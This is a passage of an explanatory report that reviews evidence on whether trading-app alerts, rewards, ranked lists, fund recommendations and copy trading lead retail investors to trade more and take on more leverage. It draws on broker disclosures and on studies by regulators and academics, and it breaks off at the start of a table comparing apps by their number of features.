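As the content becomes more moreish, sessions grow by half. A platform that takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users will think it is doing well, even as the benefit to users falls to zero. Just past that point, the user decides on reflection that visiting isn't worthwhile and quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the longest sessions always leave the user with a net benefit of zero.

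Longer sessions can also mean that users benefit more. If *p* stayed at 0 and better content raised *q* from 0.8 to about 0.87, sessions would again last 7.5 items, but the net benefit would be 3.75. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish this case from the one in which users gain nothing. In other cases, more moreish content is also more enjoyable, so the benefit rises with engagement for a while and then falls. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore don't treat all engagement as harmful.

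In trading, each item in the model is a trade. The impulsive self seems realistic enough, since several regulators have found, in research summarised by IOSCO, that retail investors tend to focus too much on the present and respond strongly to immediate gratification. An alert that opens a pre-filled order form gives the reflective self very little time.

Users in the model correctly judge whether a visit is worthwhile on average, so their expected benefit never falls below zero. But traders who overestimate their own skill can have a negative expected benefit and go on losing for years.

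Brokers also know more than most online platforms about how their users fare. Kleinberg and colleagues contrast online platforms, which rarely see whether their content did anyone any good, with restaurants, which know what is in the food they serve. A broker is closer to the restaurant because it knows each customer's exact profit or loss. Profit isn't the same as investor welfare, since a hedge can work as intended and still lose money, but it is a much better guide to welfare than session length. A broker therefore usually can't claim, as a social network plausibly can, that it doesn't know whether its users are better off.

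### What brokers disclose about their systems

Robinhood's annual report lists chat support, customer service, fraud detection and the newsfeed among its uses of machine learning. In the newsfeed, it sorts articles and delivers "highly relevant and varied news" about companies, shares and cryptocurrencies. The report doesn't explain how Robinhood measures relevance. An article could count as relevant because customers read it to the end or because they traded after opening it, and those two measures would probably produce quite different feeds.

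The company also describes an in-house system for running experiments on product changes, again without naming the measures it uses to choose between versions. It is more open about order routing. Statistical models send each order to the market makers that have given customers the best prices in the past, an objective that serves the customer.

More trading would serve some of Robinhood's business goals. The company describes itself as "laser focused on being the top platform for active traders", and its list of business risks includes the need to deepen customers' engagement to keep growing. These goals are weak evidence about what its recommenders optimise, because a company can have such goals without building them into a ranking model.

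Plus500 comes closer to naming an objective. It uses marketing technology "powered by big data and AI", with strict limits on return on investment, to control the cost of finding customers. Such a system would tend to target people who resemble the broker's most profitable customers. But Plus500 uses it to advertise to people who haven't joined yet, and the company's results don't describe how the app ranks products for existing customers.

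Outsiders can see that brokers have a financial incentive to promote leveraged products in their apps' rankings, and the tools to do it, but they usually can't see what the rankings are based on. A broker might rank products by revenue, by taps or simply by the day's price moves. The FCA found that all 12 firms in its review were aware of the need to use features such as notifications responsibly, but this doesn't reveal what their software maximises. IOSCO warns of a potential conflict of interest when brokers use engagement features to increase revenue at investors' expense.

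### Does a broker lose when its customers do?

Brokers can reasonably reply that a customer who has lost everything stops paying charges, so a sensible company would train its algorithms to help customers avoid such losses.

Whether a broker gains from pushing leverage depends on lifetime value, the total revenue it can expect from a customer. In the simplest case, this equals monthly revenue divided by the monthly chance that the customer leaves. Suppose a cautious customer brings in £20 a month and has a 2% chance of leaving each month, which makes them worth £1,000. With high leverage, the same person might bring in £150 a month and have a 12% chance of leaving, which makes them worth £1,250. Pushing leverage pays as long as it raises revenue by a larger factor than it raises the chance of leaving. In this example, it stops paying once the monthly chance of leaving goes above 15%.

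Plus500's results allow a rough estimate of customer turnover. In 2024, 254,138 customers made at least one trade. In 2025, 242,440 did, of whom up to 104,902 were new. If all the new customers traded, only about 137,500 of the 2024 customers came back, and around 46% did not. However, some new customers may never have traded, and some returning ones may have skipped 2024. The figures also don't show how many customers left because of losses and how many got bored.

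A broker can withstand losing many customers if it quickly recovers the cost of recruiting them. Plus500 spent an average of $1,267 to recruit each new customer in 2025 and earned an average of $3,268 from each active customer. A new customer who brought in that average would cover the recruitment cost in less than five months, though new customers probably bring in less than established ones.

Other figures support the brokers' reply. Customers of more than five years produced about half of Plus500's CFD revenue in 2025, up from 24% in 2022, according to Finance Magnates' *Plus500 Reports Half Its Revenue Now Comes From Customers Trading Over Five* (2026). The article notes that CFD brokers rarely publish such figures and that the industry has long faced questions about how quickly its customers leave. Part of the increase may have come from people who opened accounts during the trading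 boom of 2020 and had reached five years by the end of 2025. A broker can also have a loyal core of customers while many of the others leave quickly. The loyal ones may be richer or better at trading.

The reply is more convincing for a company like Robinhood, which earns about $187 a year from each customer and hopes to also provide their bank account, credit card and pension. A 25-year-old who loses everything on options and leaves could cost it decades of income. But that risk only affects what customers see if someone builds it into the recommender. Because thirty-day revenue is much easier to measure than thirty-year revenue, a company that sincerely wants customers for life can still train its ranking model to maximise the next month's revenue.

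Training on lifetime value would fix that mismatch and would probably spare some customers the most dangerous products, but the broker's interests would still differ from the customer's. In the Kleinberg model, the platform with the longest sessions avoids driving its users away, yet they get no benefit from using it. The customer with the highest lifetime value to a broker could be someone who loses a little every month and tops up the account on payday.

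## Do alerts and rewards make investors take more risk?

Alerts make people trade more, in both real accounts and experiments. They may also make people use more leverage, but this is less certain. The best evidence comes from one CFD broker, whose customers used slightly more leverage after a push message. Points and prizes also increase trading, even when they are worth almost nothing, but the experiments that tested them did not offer leverage. Nearly all of this research concerns features that follow fixed rules.

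### Leverage after a push message

The broker that Arnold and colleagues studied allowed leverage of up to 10:1 on shares and began sending push messages in February 2017. Because each message went to only about 1% of customers, many others traded the same share at the same time without receiving one.

For each recipient, the researchers compared the last trade in any share in the week before the message with the first trade in the named share in the 24 hours after it. They made the same comparison for customers who traded that share without receiving a message. Suppose recipients' average leverage rose from 6.0 to 6.3, while non-recipients' rose from 5.5 to 5.6. Recipients' leverage would probably have risen by 0.1 without the message too, so the message accounts for the other 0.2. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

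Arnold and colleagues estimated that an alert raised leverage by 0.19. They describe this as a rise of 19 percentage points, which is easy to misread as 19%. It means that exposure rose by 19% of the margin. The average trade in the data had leverage of 6.1, so the increase is only about 3%. For a customer with £100 of margin, exposure goes from about £610 to £629, and a 10% fall in the share costs an extra £1.90. Arnold and colleagues still consider the effect remarkable for such a simple message, noting that it equals 12.5% of the normal variation in a customer's leverage from trade to trade.

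Half of the trades that followed a message came within 1.35 hours of the broker sending it, and some customers probably didn't look at their phones straight away. Leverage was highest just after the message and fell over the next few hours. Arnold and colleagues see this as a sign of a quick emotional reaction. But among customers who clicked on the message, leverage rose by 0.16 both for those who looked up the share before trading and for those who didn't. Stopping to read doesn't seem to have made people more cautious, which fits their explanation less well.

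The broker also offered currency trading, with leverage of up to 400:1. A message raised leverage on these trades by about 6.4, against an average of 138:1, or nearly 5%. At 138:1, a price move of 0.7% against the investor wipes out the margin. The FCA's 2019 rules bar British retail customers from such high leverage on currencies. They also cap leverage on individual shares at 5:1, which is below the average in this study.

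### Did the broker choose people who were about to take risks?

The broker didn't choose recipients at random. In the week before a message, recipients had traded more than other customers and used more leverage, averaging 6.3 compared with 5.6 for the others. If the broker picked people it could tell were about to take more risk, their leverage would have risen even without the messages.

To account for how the broker chose customers and shares, Arnold and colleagues looked at trades that the message was not about. If the broker had picked customers who were becoming bolder in general, those customers' leverage would also have risen in shares that the message didn't mention. If it had picked shares that everyone was about to trade with more leverage, non-recipients' leverage in those shares would have risen too. The researchers subtracted both of these changes from the rise in recipients'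 leverage in the named share. This is a triple difference because it compares named shares with other shares, recipients with non-recipients, and leverage after the message with leverage before it.

About 0.10 of the rise remains after the subtraction. That is half the main estimate and 1.6% of average leverage, but is still more than chance would normally produce. Recipients' leverage on other shares had risen by 0.11. The broker may have favoured customers who were becoming bolder, or a message about one share may make people bolder in everything they trade. In the second case, the triple difference removes part of the real effect. These results suggest that a message raised leverage in the named share by between 0.1 and 0.2.

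The triple difference can't detect whether a broker matches particular customers with particular shares. For example, a broker might know that one customer bets heavily on a certain carmaker whenever its share price drops, and message that customer on the day of a drop. Some matching did take place, since 15% of recipients had traded the named share in the previous week, compared with 1% of non-recipients.

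Arnold and colleagues ran three checks for this:

- They looked only at customers who had never traded the named share. Leverage still rose, by 0.14.
- They left out customers who had viewed the broker's page on the share in the previous week. The rise was 0.19, the same as in the full sample.
- They compared recipients' trades after a message with trades by the same customers in the same shares after similar price moves, before the broker sent any messages. Leverage was about 1.0 higher in the later period.

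The last result is five times the main estimate, and the messages probably account for only part of it. It compares two periods without a group of customers who received no messages, so any general rise in leverage would look like an effect of the messages. The other two checks are more convincing. They make deliberate matching less likely but can't rule it out, because a broker knows more about its customers than which shares they have traded or looked up. Sending messages to randomly selected customers would settle the question.

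### Extra trades and extra leverage

A message adds far more risk when it causes a trade than when it raises the leverage on a trade that would have happened anyway. On $100 of margin, a message that only raises the leverage adds about $19 of exposure, while one that causes a trade at 6.3:1 adds $630.

The messages caused extra trades. In the 24 hours after a message, recipients made about 1.4 extra trades in the named share for every 100 messages, and they didn't trade other shares any less. Without a message, an average customer traded any particular share about once in 3,300 days. Some of the extra trades closed positions, which reduces risk, but on balance positions grew. Among customers who traded, positions in the named share grew by an extra 3.7% of the money they had deposited, compared with an average position of about 13%. The estimate of 0.19 excludes the extra trades because it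 compares only people who traded.

Alerts also raised trading at Robinhood, where most customers own shares outright. Moss (2022), in *How Do Brokerages' Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing*, studied the notifications that Robinhood sends automatically when a share that a customer owns or follows moves 5% in a day. There were about 25% more retail trades in the share in the 15 minutes after a notification than in the 15 minutes before. A 5% move attracts traders with or without a notification, so Moss adjusted for the trading of professionals, who saw the same price but got no message from Robinhood. Tests using 4% moves and Robinhood outages also suggested that the notifications caused the increase. Moss estimates that about 1% of the Robinhood customers who owned the share traded it within the hour, which is close to the CFD broker's figure of 1.4%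 of messages followed by a trade within a day.

The effect on risk was mixed because Robinhood's customers mostly traded against the price move. After a rise, sales made up 75% of the extra trades, and after a fall, purchases made up 83%. Selling part of a holding reduces the amount at risk, so some of these notifications lowered people's exposure. Moss measured trades, not leverage, and the market-wide data doesn't show what else a customer owned.

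In an online experiment reported in *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican used an app that sent an alert whenever a price had moved in the same direction three times in a row. When price moves were random, the alerts contained no useful information, but some participants still sold after rises and bought after falls because they expected the price to return to its earlier level. The alerts helped participants with accurate beliefs about prices to learn, but reinforced the mistakes of the others.

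Some alerts are useful. Robinhood argues that people who don't watch the market all day may miss something important. This is especially true of people with leveraged positions, which the broker might close within hours. A message to a customer whose position is about to be closed is very different from one about a share they have never owned. In the CFD study, 87% of first messages about a share went to people who had never traded it or looked it up.

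### Random assignment, without leverage

Experiments avoid the problem of targeting by choosing at random who sees each feature. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports an FCA experiment with 9,140 people in Britain, about half of whom used trading apps. Each had 50p of real money to invest in a simulated app with nine assets, three each of low, medium and high risk. After choosing their first investments, they could trade for five minutes at a fee of 2% per trade, or switch to a typing task that paid 1p for each short code they copied.

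All nine assets had the same expected growth, so riskier assets didn't offer higher returns on average. The best plan was to invest once and spend the five minutes typing. People using the plain version of the app still made 13.6 trades on average.

Everyone else saw the same app with one added feature:

- **Flashing prices** turned green or red as they changed.
- **Push notifications** appeared every 15 seconds, even during the typing task, with messages such as "Is it time to buy or sell?" and news of a company's recent gains.
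- **A leaderboard** ranked traders by their returns.
- **Points and a prize draw** gave people a 70% chance of 1,000 points each time they bought something. More points meant a better chance of winning £10. With about 10,000 people in the draw, the average ticket was worth 0.1p.

| Version of the app | Trades per person | Share of trades in the riskiest assets | Share of final portfolio in the riskiest assets |
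|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.6 | 36% | 30% |
| Flashing prices | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Push notifications | +1.5 (11%) | +3.5 points | No clear change |
| Leaderboard | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Points and prize draw | +1.6 (12%) | +2 points | No clear change |

Notifications raised the share of risky trades by 3.5 percentage points from a base of 36%. That is an increase of about 10%, the figure in the results section, although the summary gives 8%. Points and prizes raised the share by about 6%, but this result is less certain. It would have failed the stricter statistical test that Gathergood and colleagues set for the number of trades and the final portfolio.

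If people were buying and selling the same risky assets repeatedly, they could make more of their trades in risky assets without ending up with a riskier portfolio. But the experiment doesn't rule out a small effect on the final portfolio. The estimate for notifications is a rise of 1.6 points, with a margin of error of about two points.

The notifications mentioned only medium- and high-risk shares, never the low-risk funds. Their effect on risky trades may therefore show only that people trade whatever they get alerts about. Real alerts have a similar bias if they are triggered by big price moves, because volatile shares have more of those moves. In the CFD data, shares had an average volatility of 39% in months when the broker sent a message about them and 29% in other months.

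Participants in the FCA's experiment could not borrow or trade CFDs. Gathergood and colleagues say they didn't explore whether these features affect leveraged positions or lead people to deposit more money.

None of the features made a clear difference to trading profits, but prices were too random for five minutes of trading to show one. Returns varied by nearly 29 percentage points from person to person, while an extra trade lowered them by about 0.1 points. All four features reduced the number of codes people typed in the typing task, by between 8% and 25%, which cost them up to about 4p. Flashing prices and the leaderboard reduced typing without clearly raising the number of trades. People spent longer on the app but didn't look at its information on risk and past performance any more often, and with flashing prices they looked at it less.

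### Points, badges and confetti

Points had a larger effect in Canada. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) describes a trial in which 2,430 people traded six made-up shares over seven simulated weeks. They started with $10,000 of pretend money, and their final balance could add as much as $1.70 to their pay. One group also earned 100 points for every trade. It took 1,200 points to make one cent, and the most anyone could make from points was about eight cents. This group made 39% more trades than people who got no points.

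Gathergood and colleagues suggest that fees may explain why the British effect was so much smaller. Trading was free in the Ontario trial, so it took little to make another trade seem worthwhile. In its fees, the Ontario design is closer to an app that charges no commission on shares, and the British design is closer to a CFD broker, whose customers pay a spread on every trade. The Ontario trial can't show whether points make people take more risk, because its designers chose six shares with similar risk and offered no leverage.

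Rewards with no cash value can also increase trading. In Chapkovski and colleagues' experiment, confetti and achievement badges increased trading volume by 5.17%. People with lower financial literacy tended to prefer the platform version with these features, so customers of apps that use them may trade more partly because of who joins.

A reward's effect on risk seems to depend on what people have to do to earn it. Gathergood and colleagues describe an experiment by Broihanne, which the French market regulator commissioned in 2023. Badges for holding a risky portfolio could lead people to put more money into the risky asset, and badges for a safe portfolio could do the same for the safe asset. Confetti after trades didn't change how much risk people took. If these results hold in real apps, points for every trade would mainly encourage more trading, and a broker that wanted to encourage caution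 could award points for something other than trading.

Small details of the order screen can also affect how much people invest. *Digital Engagement Practices in Mobile Trading* describes an experiment in which people saw a company's results in red or green and then either swiped to trade or clicked and confirmed. The colour and the trading method together affected the amount they invested. A confirmation step is a common safeguard against hasty orders, so removing it might matter more when the order is leveraged, but the experiment did not test leverage.

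### Who responds most

In the CFD study, a message raised men's leverage by 0.20 and women's by 0.07, though the figure for women was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The increase was 0.21 for customers under 35 and 0.14 for those aged 55 and over. It was 0.21 for customers with little trading experience and 0.18 for more experienced ones. Customers reacted more strongly to messages about shares they were losing money on (0.15) than to messages about shares they were making money on (0.02).

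Arnold and colleagues report all of these gaps as statistically significant, but the margins of error in their tables are reason for more caution. If the groups are treated as independent, only the gap between men and women is larger than chance would usually produce. The gaps by age and experience could easily be due to chance, and the gap between losing and winning positions is borderline. That last result should be tested again, because people who raise their leverage to win back a loss are the ones an alert could hurt most.

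The FCA's experiment gives some support to the finding on age. People aged 18 to 34 ended up with riskier portfolios when they saw notifications, the leaderboard, or points and prizes, though participants as a whole did not. Flashing prices and the leaderboard increased trading more among people with low financial literacy than among others.

In the experiment, by contrast, notifications and points increased trading more among women than among men. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because one measured leverage and the other counted trades. Women were also only 8% of the CFD broker's customers, and those who open a CFD account are probably less typical than the women in an online panel. A rule that assumed only young men were at risk from alerts would have weak support.

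### Fifty pence and a real account

People may take risks with 50p that they wouldn't take with their savings. They may also trade in an experiment because they assume the researchers want them to. The British participants made almost 14 trades in five minutes, while the average customer in the CFD study made fewer than one a week. The exact percentages from these experiments therefore shouldn't be applied to real apps. Their general direction is easier to trust, at least for alerts, because customers of the CFD broker and Robinhood also traded more after receiving one. The studies covered here don't provide similar evidence from real accounts for points and prizes.

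Experiments could also underestimate the effects. Participants saw one feature for a few minutes, and the prizes were tiny. A real app can combine several features and run them for years, though people may get used to them. Gathergood and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show long-term effects or what happens with much more money at stake.

The CFD study examines leveraged trading with real money, but its data come from one broker and end in March 2018. The broker's customers had chosen to open a CFD account, so, as Arnold and colleagues recognise, they may have been more willing to take risks than most investors. None of these studies combined random assignment with real leveraged accounts.

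There is less evidence on whether alerts make people poorer. In the CFD data, trades that followed a message earned about the same return as other trades, but the estimate is imprecise and consistent with a difference of one percentage point per trade in either direction. Share prices mostly rose during the period and the average trade in the sample made a profit of 0.9%, so extra leverage would have looked less harmful than in a falling market. The comparison also excludes the long-run cost of trading more often, and each share trade at this broker cost 0.24%.

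The Irish Times' *Price alerts will make you poorer, not richer* (2023) describes a study that compared 932 Taiwanese investors who used price alerts with a control group who didn't. The study found that the alerts lowered performance by about 2% a year, which the researchers blamed on excessive trading caused by overconfidence. These investors chose the share and price for each alert themselves. People who do that may already be more eager to trade, so the figure is weaker evidence about messages that a broker decides to send.

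### Alerts that a recommender chooses

*Push to Read and Trade*, a 2025 conference poster by Chen, studies mobile news notifications on a platform whose recommender matches news to individual investors. When people received a notification, they spent longer reading news and clicked on more of the shares it mentioned, especially shares they already owned or followed. These findings measure attention, so they don't show whether notifications lead investors to borrow to buy shares.

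Matching customers with shares makes a notification's effect harder to measure, because people who receive news about a share may already have been planning to buy it. Arnold and colleagues had the same problem with their broker, but a learned model is likely to match customers with shares much more closely than that broker did.

The CFD data provide limited evidence on how matching alerts more closely to customers would affect leverage. Leverage rose by 0.12 among customers who had already traded and researched the named share, and by 0.14 among those who had done neither, a difference too small to mean much. Personalised alerts might therefore produce a larger number of leveraged trades without raising the leverage on each one.

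Brokers could use their own records to check whether alerts and rewards make investors take more risk. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices* (2024), a review of deceptive design in investing, found "enormous gaps" in the evidence, partly because platforms have shared little data with researchers and the public.

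## Do ranked lists, personalised recommendations and copy trading raise risk?

Ranked lists, personalised recommendations and copy trading all change what people buy. The clearest evidence of extra risk comes from two laboratory experiments on copy trading, in which people chose riskier investments when they could copy a successful trader. Lists and recommendations steer people toward shares and funds that often do badly afterwards, but this doesn't prove that people take more risk overall. None of the experiments offered leverage, and the main studies of lists and recommendations on real platforms didn't measure it.

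### Lists of shares that have just moved

Robinhood's app had a "Top Mover" list of the 20 shares whose prices had changed most since the previous day's close. It mixed gainers with losers, whereas most financial websites list them separately and tend to display gainers more prominently. In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2020) used this difference to test whether the list affected what people bought. They had counts of how many Robinhood customers held each share between May 2018 and August 2020. Robinhood customers bought big losers about as heavily as big gainers, while retail investors in general preferred gainers.

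The list itself probably caused some of the buying, though Robinhood may also attract more bargain hunters. The list excluded companies worth less than $300 million, and the researchers found that shares just above that limit gained more new Robinhood holders than shares just below it with similar price moves. Customers' tastes are unlikely to shift at exactly $300 million, and there was no such jump at $250 million, where nothing about the list changes. *Examining High-Frequency Patterns in Robinhood Users' Trading Behavior* (Ardia, Aymard and Cenesizoglu, 2024) used data from within the trading day and found that Robinhood customers preferred big losers to big gainers, and that daily data understate this.

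Robinhood customers also tended to buy the same shares as one another. On an average day, ten shares accounted for 35% of their net buying, compared with 24% for retail investors in general. Barber and colleagues identified 4,884 "herding" episodes, in which a share was among the 0.5% with the largest percentage rise in Robinhood holders that day. The average share rose 14% on the day of the episode, then underperformed the market by 4.7% over the next 20 trading days. In the 45 most extreme episodes, when the number of holders rose by at least 750%, they underperformed the market by an average of 19.6% over the same period.

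The list was only one cause of herding, so these figures don't measure the harm it did. Many customers also swapped tips on Reddit, and 73% of the episodes appeared in a separate measure of herding among all retail investors. The later losses were confined to companies worth less than $1 billion. Robinhood customers' combined holdings did not reliably beat or trail standard benchmarks, so the bad purchases were a small part of what they owned.

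At 5:1 leverage, a 4.7% fall would cost 23.5% of the margin. Ranking by the size of daily moves also favours leveraged funds, because a 2x fund tied to one company would almost always rank above that company's shares.

A list of popular shares had a similar effect on what people traded in a 2022 trial by Canada's Ontario Securities Commission, which also tested points. People who saw a list of the most-traded shares were 14% more likely than others to trade those shares, but they didn't trade more often. As with points, the trial couldn't show whether the list made people take more risk.

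The commission (OSC) ran a second trial with 3,509 people, described in *Gamification Revisited*. This time one group saw a table showing how many people were buying and selling each of the six shares, with no colours or helpful ordering. The table didn't affect which shares people traded. Comparing two separate trials is risky, but a short list of winners may influence people more than the same information in a plain table.

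### Recommended funds

Zhu, He and Hu (2023), in *The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors*, studied a large e-commerce platform that sells mutual funds to Chinese investors. When an investor opened a fund's page, the platform displayed the five funds of the same type with the highest returns over the past year. The recommendations followed this fixed rule and were not personalised, so two investors who looked at the same fund on the same day saw the same five. Zhu and colleagues explain that American and Chinese rules largely reserve personalised investment recommendations for qualified advisers, so many platforms rank products by past returns instead.

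The researchers used the 2015 and 2016 trading records of 12,441 investors to compare funds ranked third to fifth, which just made the list, with funds ranked sixth to eighth, which just missed it. Being on the list increased purchases by 5.6%. Fourth place brought no clear advantage over fifth, and sixth brought none over seventh, so the increase seems to come from the recommendation and not from a slightly better past return.

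Investors earned less on the recommended funds. Zhu and colleagues give the difference as 0.89 basis points, or about 9p on a £1,000 investment. They probably mean 0.89 percentage points, or £8.90, because fund returns vary so much that about 4,600 investments could hardly reveal a gap of a hundredth of a percent.

Listed funds had often reached the top partly by luck. When the platform recommended them, their past-year returns were 11.4 percentage points higher than those of the funds that just missed the list. Three months later, the gap in past-year returns was only 2.9 points. Investors also spent about a minute less researching each fund they looked at before buying a recommended one.

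Zhu and colleagues combined customers' answers to the platform's questions about income, education and debts into a measure of social and economic status. Recommendations raised purchases by about 4% among low-status investors, 2% in the middle group and 1.6% among high-status investors. The researchers conclude that only low-status investors earned significantly worse returns on recommended funds. But the estimated loss was nearly the same for the low-status group (1.13) and the middle group (1.11), and the middle group's estimate is less certain because that group was much smaller. The results support the claim that poorer and less educated investors follow recommendations more, but they don't show that only these investors earn worse returns as a result.

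A model trained on purchases could make this pattern worse, but there is very little field evidence on this. Chen's study of personalised notifications measured only attention, and the fund study measured returns but not how much risk investors took.

### How a ranking finds lucky risk-takers

Copy-trading platforms repeat a trader's positions in proportion to the money each follower commits. If the trader uses 10% of an account as margin for a 5:1 position, a follower who commits £2,000 puts up £200 and controls a £1,000 position. The follower can stop copying at any time, and the platform then closes the copied positions at the current price.

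The choice of trader matters a great deal, and a ranking by recent return is a poor guide to it. Suppose that 1,000 traders have no skill at all. Each month, each trader's chosen asset is equally likely to rise or fall by 4%. Of these traders, 920 use no leverage and 80 use 10:1, so the leveraged traders gain or lose 40% a month. Ignoring costs and forced closures, the typical results after three months are:

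| Winning months | Leveraged traders | Their return | Unleveraged traders | Their return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | +174% | 115 | +12% |
| 2 | 30 | +18% | 345 | +4% |
| 1 | 30 | −50% | 345 | −4% |
| 0 | 10 | −78% | 115 | −12% |

Leveraged traders are 8% of the total but fill the first 40 places in the ranking. A customer who copies one of the top ten has a 50% chance of losing about half their money or more over the next three months. Ranking by a full year's return would still put about 15 of the leveraged traders ahead of every unleveraged one, even though the other 65 would have lost money.

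Rankings of real traders have the same weakness, although those traders may have some skill. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) describes how platforms let customers rank traders by return over the past month or year, or by the percentage of trades that made a profit. Customers can also filter traders by country, market and time active.

When a platform ranks traders by their percentage of profitable trades, they can improve their rank by taking small profits quickly and leaving losing positions open, a habit economists call the disposition effect. In a 2018 study of eToro, Pelster and Hofmann found that traders were more prone to this effect when other people copied them.

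Some platforms, including eToro, also give each trader a single risk score. Apesteguia and colleagues list leverage, the volatility of the trader's assets and diversification among the inputs to such scores. Traders with similar scores can still face very different losses. Suppose one trader uses 10:1 leverage on a currency that usually moves 0.5% a day, and another holds a cryptocurrency without leverage that usually moves 5% a day. Both accounts move by about 5% on a typical day, so a score based on volatility would be about the same for both. But if each asset suddenly fell 10%, the first trader would lose everything and the second would lose a tenth. Feng and colleagues, citing research by Gregersen and Ørmen, also criticise the way eToro communicates risk.

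The rewards for being copied may encourage traders to gamble. In May 2018, eToro ranked almost 194,000 users, but only about 1% of them had anyone copying them. The most popular 5% of those copied traders accounted for 93% of all copying. eToro offered popular traders up to 2% a year of the money followers put into copying them, so a trader with £1 million of followers' money could earn up to £20,000 a year. An unknown trader with a £500 account might reasonably take a huge risk to reach the top of the list, since a loss would cost them only £500. That strategy could be disastrous for a follower who copies it with £20,000 of savings. IOSCO (2025) warns that people may automatically copy strategies that don't suit their finances or risk tolerance.

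### What happens when people can copy

Apesteguia and colleagues tested copy trading on 176 students in Heidelberg, who invested in a simulated market for real money. They chose between a safe asset and three others of increasing risk. In each of up to 40 periods, the riskiest asset could rise 10% or fall 3%, with a 4% chance of crashing permanently to half its starting price. Before investing, the students could simulate each risky asset as often as they liked, which gave them a good chance to learn the risks.

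Participants invested once and then chose again. In a group with no information about other people, 32.5% chose the riskiest asset the second time. A second group saw a list of 80 earlier participants' choices and profits, ranked from highest profit to lowest, and 48% chose the riskiest asset. A third group saw the same list with a "copy" button beside each name, and 65% either chose the riskiest asset or copied someone who had chosen it.

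The effect of seeing the ranking is fairly well supported. The extra effect of the button is less certain. Those two groups had only 48 people each, so the gap between 48% and 65% could be due to chance. The ranking also made people hold the riskiest asset for longer. People who chose that asset sold it after about 21 periods on average, compared with 11 in the group without the ranking. The chance of a crash is about 36% over 11 periods and 58% over 21.

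Of the 17 people who used the button, 12 copied the person at the top. More cautious people were more likely to copy, judging by their choices between simple lotteries at the start. This is worrying if they see copying as safe, because almost all of them copied someone who had taken the greatest risk available.

*Gamification and Copy Trading in Finance* (Broihanne, 2023) also tested copying in the French experiment on badges and confetti, run with students in Strasbourg. Participants started with €22 and, in each of 16 rounds, divided their money between a safe account and a risky asset that was equally likely to gain 6% or lose 4%. After every four rounds, people in one group could copy whoever had performed best in those rounds. From the fifth round on, this group put 66% of its money into the risky asset, compared with 47% in a group that couldn't copy.

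The gap of 19 percentage points overstates the effect, because the copy-trading group had already put 56% into the risky asset before anyone could copy, compared with 50% in the other group. Allowing for this, the increase is about 12 points. The groups were also small, with 49 and 53 people. Only about one person in five copied at each opportunity, yet those who didn't copy also took more risk than the comparison group. This fits the Heidelberg result that seeing a successful trader can be enough to make people take more risk.

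The second OSC trial used the same format as the first and examined which shares people traded. One group saw a social feed with posts that promoted particular shares, and another saw the exact trades of a "high performing" trader. Compared with people who saw neither, the social-feed group did 12% more of its trading in the promoted shares, and the copy-trading group did 18% more. Neither group made more trades overall. The OSC acknowledges that the copy-trading result is probably an underestimate, because participants had to enter each copied trade by hand. But the shares all had similar risk, so the trial didn't test whether copying makes people take more risk.

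A leaderboard in the same trial reduced the number of trades by 14%, which surprised the OSC. People near the top and bottom traded less, and those in the middle traded more. Fewer trades don't necessarily mean less risk, since someone in first place might hold on to a risky share.

### Can copying help novices?

Many novices lose money when they trade leveraged products on their own, so copying someone more experienced could improve their results. It could also keep them from making frequent, impulsive trades. A novice who copied a cautious trader with a diversified portfolio might take less risk than one who picked shares from a list of big movers.

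Data from eToro give this argument only limited support. Apesteguia and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Liu and others, which found that copied trades were more likely to make a profit than ordinary ones. However, the profitable copied trades earned less than profitable ordinary trades, and the losing copied trades typically lost more than losing ordinary ones. A high success rate can therefore be misleading. For example, someone who gains £10 on each of eight trades and loses £50 on each of two others loses £20 overall, despite making a profit on 80% of the trades.

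Taking more risk can also be sensible for people who are too cautious. In Broihanne's experiment, the risky asset gained 1% a round on average and the safe account paid nothing. The people who could copy therefore had an expected payoff roughly 50 cents higher than the comparison group's over the last 12 rounds. Whether that made them better off depends on how much they minded the risk.

Apesteguia and colleagues argue that copying made people worse off. Judging by their lottery choices, only one of the 48 people who could copy should have wanted the riskiest asset, but 31 chose it or tried to copy someone who had. That comparison probably overstates the effect of copying, because 22% of all participants chose the riskiest asset even before seeing anyone else's results, although their lottery choices implied that fewer than 2% would. People seem to accept more risk in a simulated market than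 in a plain lottery, so the 32.5% who chose the riskiest asset without seeing a ranking are a better benchmark. By that standard, copying still led many people to choose more risk than they otherwise would have.

Information about other traders doesn't always increase risk-taking. In a 2016 experiment by Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele, people who could observe other traders ended up with less risky portfolios. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that this may be because participants also learned about outcomes that could have happened but didn't. A ranking by profit instead puts the luckiest outcomes first. In the Heidelberg experiment, 29% of the people who could copy others looked only at the top five names and never saw how badly the riskiest asset could turn out.

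The group that could copy still earned the most money in that experiment. Most copiers followed the top-ranked trader, who unexpectedly switched to a less risky asset in the second round and did well with it.

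## Do trading apps cause losses, or attract people who would lose anyway?

Customers of British trading apps with many engagement features trade more, and have large losses more often, than customers of plainer apps. Almost all the difference in losses disappears after allowing for who used CFDs or crypto. People who want risky products may choose the apps that offer them, but an app's design may also lead people to buy products they wouldn't otherwise have bought. Account records can't yet separate these explanations. Still, the effects of alerts and rewards in experiments are much too small to explain most of the extra trading.

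### Comparing customers across apps

*Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025, published as FCA Occasional Paper 66) compared customers of several of Britain's largest trading apps and platforms. The researchers counted each app's engagement features, such as leaderboards, notifications and default amounts for investing and leverage, and grouped the apps as low (none or one), medium (two to four) or high (five or more). This count gives a confetti animation the same weight as a high default for leverage. It also doesn't distinguish notifications chosen by a fixed rule from those chosen by a learned model.

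The records cover November and December 2021, March to June 2022, and November 2022. They include 176,159 people who had more than £100 invested at some point. The researchers matched 61% of them with files from a credit reference agency and used the files to estimate after-tax income and identify people with serious debts.

A "large loss" in this study means losses on closed positions totalling more than 2% of a person's after-tax income over the seven months. For someone on the sample's median income, the threshold is £426.

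| | Low-feature apps | Medium-feature apps | High-feature apps |
|---|---|---|---|
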